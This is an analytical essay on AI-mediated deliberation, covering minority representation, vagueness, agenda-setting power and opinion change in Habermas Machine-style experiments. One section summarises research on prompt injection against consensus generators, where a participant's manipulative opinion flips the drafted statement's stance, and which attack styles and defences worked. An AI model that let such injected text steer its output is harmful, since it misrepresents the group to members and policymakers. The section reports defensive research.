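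Across the experiments, the minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals mainly to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. Since members on the whole preferred the revised statements, the machine does not seem to have gained the minority's support at the expense of the majority's.

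How far we can trust these figures depends on how well the scale tracks what people think. The scores of members' written opinions correlated with their position ratings at 0.64, which means they account for 41 per cent (0.64 squared) of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest must come from the way people write, since a 65-word paragraph may not show how strongly somebody agrees. The weights are also averages over hundreds of rounds, which could include many statements that gave the minority too much weight and many that gave it too little.

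Another problem is that a statement with no position would do well on this measure. If a group has members on both sides, a statement such as "this is an important question with strong arguments on each side" will usually score between them, so it counts as within the group's range. If the two sides are equally far from the middle, for example at 0.2 and 0.8, the same statement gives the minority a weight of 0.5, however small the minority is. The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 could therefore mean that the revised statements included more of what the minority had written, or that they were more hedged. The experiment with the critiques makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the second.

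### Minority views in summaries of hundreds of opinions

Research on larger groups has found that language models represent minorities less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, which contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics ranging from tipping to tariffs. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one question, then rated how well a summary reflected their perspective and how informative and neutral it was, and said whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

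The researchers used these human judgements to train a smaller model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models. To study minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the effects of the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives.

In one analysis, the minority was people who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. In the other, a program identified the minority by picking out the opinions least like their neighbours in an embedding. Under both definitions, the summaries represented the minority less well than everyone else. The gaps below are on DeliberationJudge's scale from 0 to 1.

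| Who counted as the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most others disagreed with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose opinions were unusual in content | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The scale from 0 to 1 covers eight points of the original ratings, because the researchers stretched it to fit side-by-side comparisons as well. A gap of 0.04 is therefore about a third of a point on the five-point scale that the human judges used, and a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 or 0.002. They repeated the analysis of unusual opinions on all ten questions and found an average gap of 0.036. Each model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040, so a better model made little difference.

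These scores are predictions by a trained model, DeliberationJudge, and nobody asked the people in the minority whether they felt represented. The model's predictions correlated with human judgements at about 0.48, which was higher than for any general-purpose model the researchers tried but leaves a lot of room for error. DeliberationJudge might also be worse at recognising an unusual opinion in a summary than a common one, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

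"Minority" also has a different meaning here than in the DeepMind experiments, where it meant the smaller side of a question. On tariffs, the program looked for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided. For example, it found a supporter who thought tariffs were good for public discourse because they restart conversations about race. Many of the people who described themselves as a minority had written fairly common things, often that they weren't sure and that more data was needed. The minority found by the program and the self-described minority had less than a tenth of their members in common.

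Both sets of results can therefore be right, because a statement can give the smaller side its full weight and still omit every unusual reason on either side. This omission matters most for reasoned agreement, because an argument that only one person has thought of can't change anyone else's mind if the draft leaves it out.

### Who drops out of a parliamentary summary

Summaries of parliamentary debates leave out speakers for reasons that have little to do with what they said. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches in total.

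Standard measures of summary quality would have missed the errors the researchers were looking for. In an invented debate about office spending, John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul thinks this would be a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, gives 0.72 to a summary that swaps John's and Paul's positions and 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase.

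Cunningham and colleagues therefore checked each speaker separately. They had another language model reconstruct each speaker's argument from the finished summary, then compared the reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary had left a speaker out, the model had nothing to reconstruct that speaker's argument from. With this method, the swapped summary's score falls to 0.50, below the paraphrase's 0.56. Three human experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 per cent of them accurate.

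Speaking order had the largest effect. Most of the models represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate less well than those who spoke early, late or both. The two smallest models often left the middle speakers out entirely. The effect was weakest in GPT-5. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly reduce it.

Splitting up the work did reduce the effect of speaking order. In the most effective version, which reduced it in all five models, the model first summarised each speech separately under headings such as the speaker's position and proposals. It then combined all the positions, all the proposals and so on, and wrote the final summary from these.

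The models still represented speakers of languages with less text online less accurately. Some of this may be measurement error, because the tool that compared the texts is less reliable in those languages. The gap persisted even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, although these may have lost information. Several models also included more of what left-of-centre speakers had argued. In one small model, this gap became visible only after the stepwise method had reduced the effect of speaking order, because the model had previously left out so many speakers of every party.

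A group statement doesn't name individuals, so the results of a test of who said what don't apply to it directly. But they are relevant to the proposal to divide a large public into virtual tables of ten and merge the tables' statements. This could keep the AI from overlooking people whose comments appear in the middle of a long input. It could also lose a view that one person at every table holds, if each table's statement omits that view before anyone can see how common it is.

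### Why small groups and large ones may differ

The simplest difference is space. A 126-word statement for five people has about 25 words per person, while even a 1,000-word summary of 300 opinions has only about three. The summary has to leave out most individual points, and a model that looks for points many people share will leave out the rare ones first.

Each member of a small group also has more influence over which draft the Habermas Machine chooses. In a group of five, a draft that one person dislikes risks losing a fifth of the predicted votes. That person can then critique the draft and vote again on the revised statement. The models that wrote the DeliberationBank summaries worked only from instructions and a set of opinions. No step checked whether a particular person would recognise her view in the summary, and she had no chance to object.

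These explanations are plausible, but the studies can't show which matters most, because they differ in group size, training, critiques and the measure of fairness all at once. Size alone may not be the main problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the summaries' average scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. That average covers all four qualities, so it could hide a loss for minorities. The same study found that the order of the opinions had no consistent effect, even with 1,000 opinions. The parliamentary summaries were harder to write because they had to credit long speeches to named people.

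To separate the causes, researchers would need to run a tuned system and a prompted one on the same questions, in groups of five and groups of 300, and ask every participant how well the resulting statement represents their view. So far, the good results for minorities come from groups of about five, so they give little reason to expect the same from a national consultation.

### Winning support by saying little

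A statement can also match what everyone thinks because it commits nobody to anything, like the phrase "a greater voice" in the voting-age draft.

People rewarded for winning approval may turn to such wording, just as a machine may. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a tool that 44 university students used to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should hire domestic applicants first. GPT-4.1 predicted how much each of 90 interviewed people would support a draft, and the students revised their drafts to raise the predicted support, with a $50 bonus for those who got the most support. One group used the full tool, which let them listen to the interviewees explain their views. The control group saw only the distribution of predicted support.

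One student in the control group described trying to sound neutral by adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". A student with the full tool concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Predicted support rose from near 50 per cent to about 70 to 75 per cent in both groups.

Ravi and colleagues scored the drafts' quality separately to see what kind of statement had won this support. Part of their scheme rates specificity from 0 to 3. The last column illustrates this scale with examples about the voting age.

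| Score | What the statement contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aim that anyone could share | Young people should have a greater voice. |
| 1 | A direction, but no details | The voting age should come down. |
| 2 | At least one definite number or condition | People should vote at 16 in local elections. |
| 3 | Several details that work together | People should vote at 16 in local elections from 2030, once every school teaches two years of politics, paid for by the education ministry. |

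The scorer judges only the text, not how many people liked it, so a statement can be popular and specific, popular and empty, or specific and unpopular. Two people first used the scheme on 12 statements, revising its instructions until they largely agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same statements before scoring the full set. Its agreement with the two people on specificity was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

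The scheme also gives up to two points for justification (*J*) and one for acknowledging other perspectives (*P*). A valid statement with specificity *S* gets an overall quality of

*Q* = (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*) / 3.

The control group's statements averaged 0.35 on this measure and the other group's averaged 0.46, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Support was similar in both groups, so Ravi and colleagues conclude that quality and popularity are different things.

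The overall score is a poor guide to vagueness, however. A statement that acknowledges both sides but proposes nothing gets (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33, while "Raise the minimum wage to $15", which earns 2 out of 3 for specificity and nothing else, gets only (2/3)/3 = 0.22. The two groups differed mainly on the point for acknowledging other perspectives, where they averaged 0.31 and 0.59. Their specificity was nearly equal, at 1.57 and 1.68 out of 3. The students' accounts show that people use vague wording when they want more support, but the scores don't show that the control group, which finished with more support without knowing people's reasons, wrote vaguer drafts. That support was also predicted by a model, whose predictions matched the interviewees' known positions 82 per cent of the time.

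The evidence is mixed on whether the Habermas Machine outperforms human mediators by being vague. The outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', which is evidence against this explanation. But a statement can inform readers about every side of a dispute without proposing anything definite. The speed-limit statement, from the machine's predecessor, would probably score 1 for specificity, because it favours stricter enforcement but gives no figure or means. On Habermolt, too, statements specific enough to act on tended to lose support.

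DeepMind has published the human feedback from its experiments, so the question is fairly easy to test. Coders who can't see the ratings could score each statement's specificity from 0 to 3, then check whether members of the same group endorsed the more specific of two statements less strongly. They could also compare initial statements with revised ones. If the revised statements are just as specific, the minority's extra weight after the critiques probably comes from what the minority wrote. If they are vaguer, hedging may explain some of that weight.

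## Why more than one statement could win agreement

Even a specific statement that reports everyone's views correctly may be only one of several that the group would endorse. The drafter chooses which of these statements members get to judge, a power that political scientists call agenda setting.

### Five members and a minimum wage

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the standard model to explain how officials get budgets through local referendums. One body, the setter, makes a single proposal, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback that the setter doesn't control takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget. The setter knows what the voters want. Each voter supports the proposal if they prefer it to the fallback, even if they would prefer some third option to both.

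Suppose five members want a minimum wage of £10, £11, £12, £13 and £14. Each prefers whichever figure is nearer to their own, and the fallback is £9. A member who wants *m* prefers a draft *x* to a lower fallback *q* when

*q* < *x* < 2*m* − *q*.

The member who wants £10 therefore accepts anything between £9 and £11, and the member who wants £12 accepts anything between £9 and £15. All five members accept a draft with any figure above £9 and below £11, and a majority accepts one with any figure above £9 and below £15.

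A drafter who favours high wages can propose £14.90 and win by 3 to 2, although this is more than any member wants and all five would prefer £14. A drafter who favours low wages can propose £9.10 and win unanimously. Both can truthfully report that the group endorsed their statement. All five members already agreed that the wage should be more than £9, but the drafter chose the exact figure.

The drafter's room depends on the fallback:

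| Fallback | Drafts that win a majority | Drafts that win everyone |
|---|---|---|
| £6 | £6 to £18 | £6 to £14 |
| £9 | £9 to £15 | £9 to £11 |
| £11 | £11 to £13 | none |
| £12 | none | none |

Members will accept a wider range of proposals when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve, and if it is bad enough, they will approve a sum they all think is too high. Parties negotiating over a single text face the same kind of choice at the end, and if the fallback is war, they may well accept a wide range of drafts.

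The drafter loses much of this power when members can choose among several drafts. If £12 is on the ballot next to £14.90, four of the five members prefer £12. No other figure can beat £12, because three members want £12 or less and three want £12 or more. But members can choose only from the drafts they get. If the drafter offers £13.50, £14.20 and £14.90, £13.50 wins.

### When a question has several parts

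When a group has to settle only one number, the middle member's choice gives it a stable answer. But most group statements cover several issues at once, and then there may be no stable answer.

Suppose three people are discussing the minimum wage and paid sick leave, and each cares as much about £1 on the wage as about one day of leave. Ann wants £10 and 10 days, Ben wants £14 and 10 days, and Cara wants £12 and 14 days. The table shows how far four proposals are from what each person wants. For example, £12 and 11 days is √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 from Ann's ideal.

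| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who prefers it to the proposal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12, 11 days | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | – |
| £10, 12 days | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | Ann and Cara |
| £14, 14 days | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Ben and Cara |
| £14, 7 days | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | Ann and Ben |

A majority approves each step, yet the last proposal gives less sick leave than anybody wants. All three people would vote to return to the first proposal, and the cycle could start again.

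This example illustrates a general result. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) showed that if every proposal loses a majority vote to some other proposal, a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. McKelvey points out that whoever sets the order of votes can then reach almost any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

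In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller reply that the setter's power is limited in practice. They measure that power with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the members on either side. A smaller yolk makes the outcome harder to control. Moving a group towards the centre is also much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the yolk's centre is at about £12 and 11 days. A drafter would need a rather contrived series of votes to move them from there to £14 and 7 days.

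If every proposal loses to some other proposal, there is no single majority view for a drafter to discover. The members' views still rule out many statements, and they may overlap on some points. Revel and Pénigaud call what remains possible a "reasonable representation" of the collective will. It responds to real changes in what people want, but it is fallible and depends partly on the procedure. Someone who controls the agenda can even be useful because, as Romer and Rosenthal note, agenda control always produces a decision, while open majority voting may cycle through proposals without settling on one.

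### How a machine narrows the choice before anyone votes

An AI system can set an agenda without having any preference about the minimum wage, because its prompt excludes many possible statements. In PROSE, for example, Boehmer and colleagues tell the model to write a "short, strong opinion" with "a single, clear stance", and to avoid listing several viewpoints. That suits a slate in which each statement represents people who think alike. A model given the same instruction to draft for the whole minimum-wage group would have to pick a figure. If it were prompted to find common ground instead, it might write "wages should rise" and give no figure. The same five people might endorse either statement.

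Sampling narrows the choice further. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Habermas Machine's four finalists each come from a separate batch of 16 drafts. If none of the 64 drafts proposes £12, the members can't choose it.

The selection rule also affects which statement wins. Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze method because it can override a large minority to please a slight majority. They also see a danger in its resistance to near-copies. If a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters see as interchangeable and one that insults a minority, the insult wins whenever a slight majority prefers it, because the method gives the 99 neutral statements no more weight than one.

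The alternative they propose is the proportional veto core, a set of statements that no part of the group has strong enough grounds to reject. A coalition *T* from a group of *n* people can block a draft if all its members prefer every draft in some set *S* to it, and

*μ*(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε.

Here *μ*(*S*) is the probability that the model writes a draft from *S*, and ε is a tolerance. When ε is zero, 30 per cent of the members can block a draft if they agree that more than 70 per cent of the model's possible output would be better.

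In the minimum-wage group, suppose the model is equally likely to write any figure from £9 to £15. The members who want £10 and £11 make up 40 per cent of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60 per cent of the possible drafts to it. They can block £13 because they both prefer every figure between £9 and £13, which is 67 per cent of the range. Once every coalition has blocked what it can, only figures from £11.20 to £12.80 remain. This range is much narrower than the original, but it still contains many possible statements.

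The result also depends on what the model tends to write. If it writes only figures from £12 to £15, the same rule leaves figures from £12.60 to £13.20. Chooi and colleagues accept that the range of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In their tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that needed a large ε to avoid a veto. But ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences, so the tests show that such failures are possible but not how often they occur in real groups.

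### What rankings and critiques leave open

Members of a Habermas Machine group can rank drafts and critique the winner, which Romer and Rosenthal's voters cannot do. Ranking makes it hard for £14.90 to win if a more moderate figure is on the ballot. If the first winner is £13.50 and three members write that this is too high, the next drafts should include lower figures. A majority can still keep the first winner if the revision is worse.

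Members still can't put a text of their own on the ballot, and the machine determines how much each critique changes the draft. Because members don't see one another's opinions, the member who wants £12 may never find out that four of the five would prefer £12 to £14.90. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to "barriers to entry" for rival proposals. Habermolt lowers this barrier by letting any user's agent propose a statement, although the agents may all write similar statements.

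More rounds of revision would not necessarily help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. If the range of possible policies is rich enough, as when voters divide up a sum of money, she always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the initial fallback, even though the voters are sophisticated and she can't commit to later proposals. The Habermas Machine selects statements for predicted endorsement rather than to advance a favourite policy, so the result is mainly a warning about whoever writes its instructions.

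### Opinions written to steer the draft

A participant can try to gain some of the drafter's power through prompt injection, which means writing an opinion that the model treats as an instruction. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested this on opinions from DeepMind's 2023 experiments in the UK. They used 301 questions that began with "Should", such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and set aside 62 of them for testing attacks. For each attack, they replaced one member's opinion with manipulative text and had a model draft a new statement.

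A classifier labelled each opinion as for (+1), against (−1) or ambiguous (0), and the average gave the group's net position. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model's original statement matched that position. Their agreement rate is the share of these cases in which the model's statement kept the same stance after the attack. This rate fell sharply when the group was evenly split, with a net position near zero.

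*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the study's first author, extended the work from three models to seven and compared the statements with the group's majority instead of its average. In all seven models, ambiguous statements were more vulnerable to attack than those that took a clear position. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79.2 per cent of ambiguous statements and 58 per cent of opposing ones into support. Attacks against a policy turned 49.2 per cent of ambiguous statements and 35.3 per cent of supportive ones into opposition. Attacks that gave orders or declared agreement impossible worked better than those that used emotional appeals, false authority or invented statistics. In nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties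 that want independence for their part of the UK.

Evenly split groups are an obvious target because statements for, against and in between all fit their opinions about equally well, so a small influence can decide which one the model writes. But part of the effect may come from the design of the test. If two members are for a policy, two are against and one is unsure, replacing an opponent's opinion leaves two members for and one against. Even a model that ignored the attack would then be right to write a supportive statement.

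The thesis credits "reasoning" with a large improvement, which came from training the drafting model rather than switching to an off-the-shelf reasoning model. Gudiño-Rosero added three defences to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often an attack changed the statement's stance. With no defence, the rate was 57.9 per cent. It fell to 47.7 per cent when a separate reasoning model detected and deleted suspicious texts, and to 41.6 per cent when each opinion was reduced to a stance and a list of reasons. Training the drafting model to list every member's stance and work out the majority before writing had the largest effect, cutting the rate to 20.2 per cent.

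These defences changed the stance of about 15 per cent of statements even when there was no attack. In the earlier version of the study, Gudiño and colleagues found that the defended model still tended to give evenly split groups a clear position for or against. An attacker who knows how the detector works may also be able to evade it. But the tests covered only small models that wrote a single statement, with no simulated election and no vote by members. In a full session, the other four members might reject a draft that one person had hijacked, unless it fell within the range they would accept anyway.

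### Drafting again with different models

A practical way to find out how much the drafter influences the result is to have several different models draft statements from the same opinions. Each model should draft several times, because its output also varies by chance. The members then rate the statements without knowing which model wrote which, and coders compare the positions in the endorsed statements, not the wording. If the minimum-wage group endorses £9.50 from one model, £12 from another and £14.50 from a third, its endorsement is weak evidence of which wage it wants. If all the endorsed statements are close to £12, the members' opinions probably influence the figure more than the choice of model does.

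No published study appears to have done this. The seven models in Gudiño-Rosero's study drafted from the same opinions, but no participants rated the statements. The analysis instead compared each model's statements with the majority and with its own output under attack. Low and colleagues compared ten drafting methods on the same opinions, but only AI judges assessed the results.

*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) reports the closest experiment with human participants. Thirty Greek students held 75 online sessions in pairs on six questions about health, education, water and climate. In each session, one of three models proposed a statement. If either student rejected it, the model asked for objections and revised it. The researchers measured how similar in meaning the accepted proposals were to the students' initial opinions. Out of a maximum of 1, the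 average similarity was 0.70 for ChatGPT 4.0, 0.61 for AI21's Jamba-Instruct and 0.58 for Mistral Large 2.

Pairs working with each of the three models accepted proposals, but how far those proposals were from where the students had started differed by model. We would expect this if people accept a range of texts and the drafter picks one. The evidence is weak, though, because the models worked with different pairs, and the similarity score reflects wording and level of detail as well as substance.

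Matching statements from different models would not settle the question either, because models share many habits. *The One-Word Census* (2026) had 105 models from more than twenty developers choose one word where many answers were equally valid. On one question, 95 per cent of the answers were "oak". Among answers naming a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent were "mustard". Several models might likewise settle on "a gradual increase, with support for small businesses" whatever the members had written. The test therefore needs human drafters and a control in which the same models draft from another group's opinions on the same question. If a group that wants £18 gets the same statement as a group that wants £12, the models' agreement comes from their shared habits.

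## How members' opinions moved after AI mediation

Members of a group can endorse a statement without changing their minds. The evidence on whether their opinions changed comes from the position ratings that Tessler and colleagues collected immediately before and after each session in 2023.

### The size of the shift

The main measure is group agreement. A three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Members at the neutral midpoint count for neither side, so a group with four in favour and one neutral scores 80.

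Group agreement rose by about 8 points on average in the three main cohorts, which used the Habermas Machine with its round of critiques. It did not rise in a control cohort whose members only rated one another's opinions. The 95 per cent intervals below are calculated from the article's rounded standard errors.

| Cohort | Average change in group agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main cohort 1 | +8.6 points | 4.9 to 12.3 |
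| Main cohort 2 | +9.3 points | 6.4 to 12.2 |
| Main cohort 3 | +5.9 points | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| Control cohort | −0.5 points | −2.5 to 1.5 |

The 8-point rise is equivalent to a small number of people changing sides. In a five-person group, one member who switches from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so a rise of 8 equals one such switch for every five questions discussed, or one net change of side in 25 answers. The actual number of switches may differ, because a member who moves from neutral to the majority adds only 20 points, and switches in opposite directions can cancel out.

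The rise in unanimity, though it looks more impressive, is largely the same effect measured differently. In the first cohort, every member was on the same side of the question in 22.8 per cent of cases before deliberation and 38.6 per cent afterwards, and the other two cohorts changed by similar amounts. If all the newly unanimous groups had started at four to one, they would account for 0.158 × 40 = 6.3 of the 8.6 points by which that cohort's average rose. If they had started with four on one side and one neutral, they would account for half as much. A good part of the movement may therefore have come from a last dissenter joining people who already agreed, and less of it from evenly split groups settling a dispute.

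Members' own accounts also suggest that they usually kept their views. Asked after each question whether their view had changed, they reported no change in 60.3 per cent of cases, a move closer to the group's view in 30.1 per cent, and some other change in 4.6 per cent. That is seven or eight reported moves towards the group for every 25 answers, although the net result was only about one change of side. Both figures can be right because a member can move closer to the group without changing sides. Some members may also have reported a move because they wanted to seem open-minded.

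### Switching without any deliberation

People don't always give the same answer twice, even when nothing relevant has happened in between. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate a policy on a seven-point scale before and after a seven-minute task. For one group, the task was watching an unrelated YouTube video. In that group, 17.4 per cent gave a different rating the second time, and 6.4 per cent switched between supporting the policy, opposing it and being neutral.

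Random switching of this kind can raise agreement in a divided group. If one member of a group split three to two changes sides, the split becomes either four to one, which raises the agreement score from 20 to 60, or two to three, which leaves it at 20. In a unanimous group, any switch lowers the score. Across a mixture of groups the two effects may balance, but an analysis of only divided groups would find some convergence even if the members had answered at random.

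Members of the control cohort also answered twice, so random switching should have affected them in the same way, and their average hardly moved. The rise in the main cohorts is too large and too consistent to be noise.

### Groups that only read one another's opinions

The control cohort, 372 people in 75 groups, rated one another's opinions on each question instead of group statements. Tessler and colleagues were testing whether people converge simply because they learn what others think, and they seem not to. The difference between the control groups and the mediated groups was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

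Members of the control groups could only read and rate one another's paragraphs. They couldn't ask questions, answer objections or defend claims. The summary printed with the article makes this sound like a conversation by describing the control as people who "directly exchanged views, unmediated". The result therefore shows that the machine's procedure brought groups closer together than reading and rating did, but not that the machine does better than a discussion.

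Ordinary discussion seems to bring people's opinions closer together. After their seven-minute task, Li and colleagues' participants discussed the policy by text chat in 391 groups of three, and no AI took part in the chats or drafted anything. The researchers measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group on the seven-point scale. During the chat, this distance shrank by 0.37 points in groups that had watched the video (p = 0.008), by 0.45 points in groups whose members had answered written questions about their own reasoning, and by 0.56 points in groups whose members had discussed their reasoning with a chatbot told not to take sides.

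These figures aren't comparable with the 8 points of group agreement, because one measure tracks the extremes of a group and the other counts members on each side. The people, questions and group sizes also differed. But given this study, it is hard to argue that convergence needs an AI mediator. A fair comparison would randomly assign groups to discuss the same questions either through the Habermas Machine or in a chat of the same length.

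The mediated groups differed from the control groups in several ways besides having a machine. They read a text that combined the group's opinions, while the control groups read separate paragraphs. They ranked different wordings of a shared position and saw which one won. They also wrote critiques, which made them think about the question again, and saw a revised text. Members of the control groups could see how the others were divided, which a group statement that begins with "we" doesn't show. In the voting-age group, a supporter of votes at 16 who read the other four paragraphs would have found one that agreed with her, which might have made it easier to keep her view.

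DeepMind recruited the control groups as a separate cohort, so differences between the cohorts could also have contributed to the gap. But the three main cohorts gave fairly similar results, so such differences are less likely to explain all of it.

The experiment with human mediators provides some evidence on which of these differences mattered. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that members' views converged to a similar degree in rounds where the group preferred the mediator's statement to the machine's. Since this experiment had no critiques, critiques can't be necessary for convergence. The machine may not be necessary either, and the team suggests that the convergence may come from caucus mediation itself. If so, it probably depends on a joint text written by someone who has heard each side in private.

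We should be cautious about that conclusion because the members had also read a machine-written statement in the same round, so we don't know what effect the human statement would have had alone. The analysis also includes only rounds in which a human-written statement had already won over the group, which may have involved easier questions or more agreeable groups. A better test would give some groups only human statements and others only machine statements, then compare all the rounds.

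### Movement towards the majority

Members moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. About 77 per cent of the rounds in the main cohorts (803 of 1,047) began with some disagreement. Depending on the cohort, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the initial minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

The imbalance is larger than it looks. In a group that splits four to one, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it. If everyone were equally likely to switch, minorities would grow more often than majorities. The minority averaged 29 per cent of a group, so the figures imply that each of its members was roughly three times as likely to cross over as a member of the majority. (This is a rough calculation that ignores neutral members.)

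The position ratings show the same drift. Tessler and colleagues recoded all the ratings by how far they favoured the majority's position, and found that the average member's rating had risen after deliberation. They call this drift "parallel belief updating" and distinguish it from convergence. For example, if three members who oppose votes at 16 become a little firmer and the two supporters become a little less sure, everyone has moved in the same direction, but the two sides may be as far apart as before.

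We can't tell why people moved towards the majority from the movement alone. Three people are likely to think of more reasons than two, so a draft that includes everyone's reasons will usually contain more for the majority's side. A member who weighed them all fairly would then tend to move that way, but so would one who just didn't want to be the odd one out. Minorities grew in at least a fifth of rounds, which suggests that conformity isn't the whole explanation, although random switching would also produce some of those cases.

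### Nine questions in a virtual citizens' assembly

To test the machine on a more typical group of people, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. They recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status and region. The assembly met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. It did not include the expert witnesses or fact-finding stage that real citizens' assemblies usually have.

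Group agreement rose here too. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that separate groups' opinions moved in the same direction.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
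| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum (p < 0.001 for each) and weaker for the other three (p < 0.05). The analysis was exploratory, and with nine questions, one result at the weaker level could quite easily arise by chance. Views on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but that change was not statistically significant.

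These shifts are much larger than one answer in 25. The 15-point shift on prisons means that, on balance, about one participant in seven came to agree that the country should try to have fewer prisoners. That is a large change for an hour's work on three questions. If a real assembly changed its recommendation on asylum from no to yes, the government would want to know why.

Pressure from the majority is not a good explanation for the asylum result. Only 39 per cent supported easier entry at the start, so opponents outnumbered supporters unless more than 22 per cent were neutral. Majority pressure would then have moved most groups against easier entry. Something else must have persuaded people, such as arguments made by supporters in many groups, or a slant in the drafts that the same machine wrote for every group.

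The assembly had no groups that discussed these nine questions without the machine, so its results can't separate the machine's effect from that of discussion. But separate groups can move in the same direction without an AI drafter. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants moved on average about a third of a point against police use of live facial recognition, and about as far against work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. They barely moved on public broadcasting. The direction was the same whether people had talked to the chatbot beforehand or watched the video. When many groups discuss one question, the same good arguments will probably come up in most of them.

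### The tests for bias in the drafts

Tessler and colleagues tested in two ways whether the slant of the drafts had shifted people's opinions. Both tests used the text embedding that places a statement on a line from opposition to support. For each group, they calculated the share of its statements that fell on one side of the group's median opinion, then checked whether groups with a larger share had moved further towards that side.

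In the main cohorts, the researchers tested whether statements on the majority's side went with movement towards the majority. The slope was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, giving a 95 per cent interval of about −0.08 to 0.20. In the assembly, they tested whether statements on the "agree" side went with members changing to "agree". The slope was 0.11 with the same standard error, giving an interval of about −0.03 to 0.25. Both intervals include zero, and the researchers conclude in the article's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

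That conclusion is too strong. In the assembly test, the slope is the extra share of a group that changes to "agree" when all of its statements are on the "agree" side rather than none. The estimate implies that an extra 5.5 per cent of members would change to "agree" in a group whose statements all lean that way, compared with a group whose statements are evenly balanced. The interval runs from 1.5 per cent in the opposite direction to 12.5 per cent in the direction of the lean.

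Support for easier asylum rose by 12 points, so an effect at the upper end of this range would be enough to produce that whole shift. Even the middle estimate is about as large as the shift on net zero. How much of either shift the machine caused would depend on how lopsided its drafts on those questions were. The test result is equally compatible with slant having no effect and with it having an effect big enough to matter.

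The other interval is also wide. The article doesn't give the units of this slope, but if they are also shares of members, up to 10 per cent more of the members might move to the majority in a group with only majority-side statements than in a balanced group. A net change by only 4 per cent of members would be enough to produce the average rise in group agreement.

The tests depend on differences between groups, so they would detect little of a lean that was about the same in every group. The embedding is also a rough measure of what members think, and random error in such a measure usually pulls a slope towards zero, which makes an effect harder to detect. It measures a statement's position but not how well the statement argues, so a draft could sit exactly at the group's median and still present one side's case in much better prose.

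Tessler and colleagues have a better argument against the idea that one-sided drafts caused the drift to the majority. On average, the drafts gave the minority at least its full share of weight. In the voting-age group, a statement that gives every member equal weight scores 0.5 on the embedding scale, which is on the minority's side of the median opinion, 0.3. If people were simply moving towards the text's position, the majority should have shrunk.

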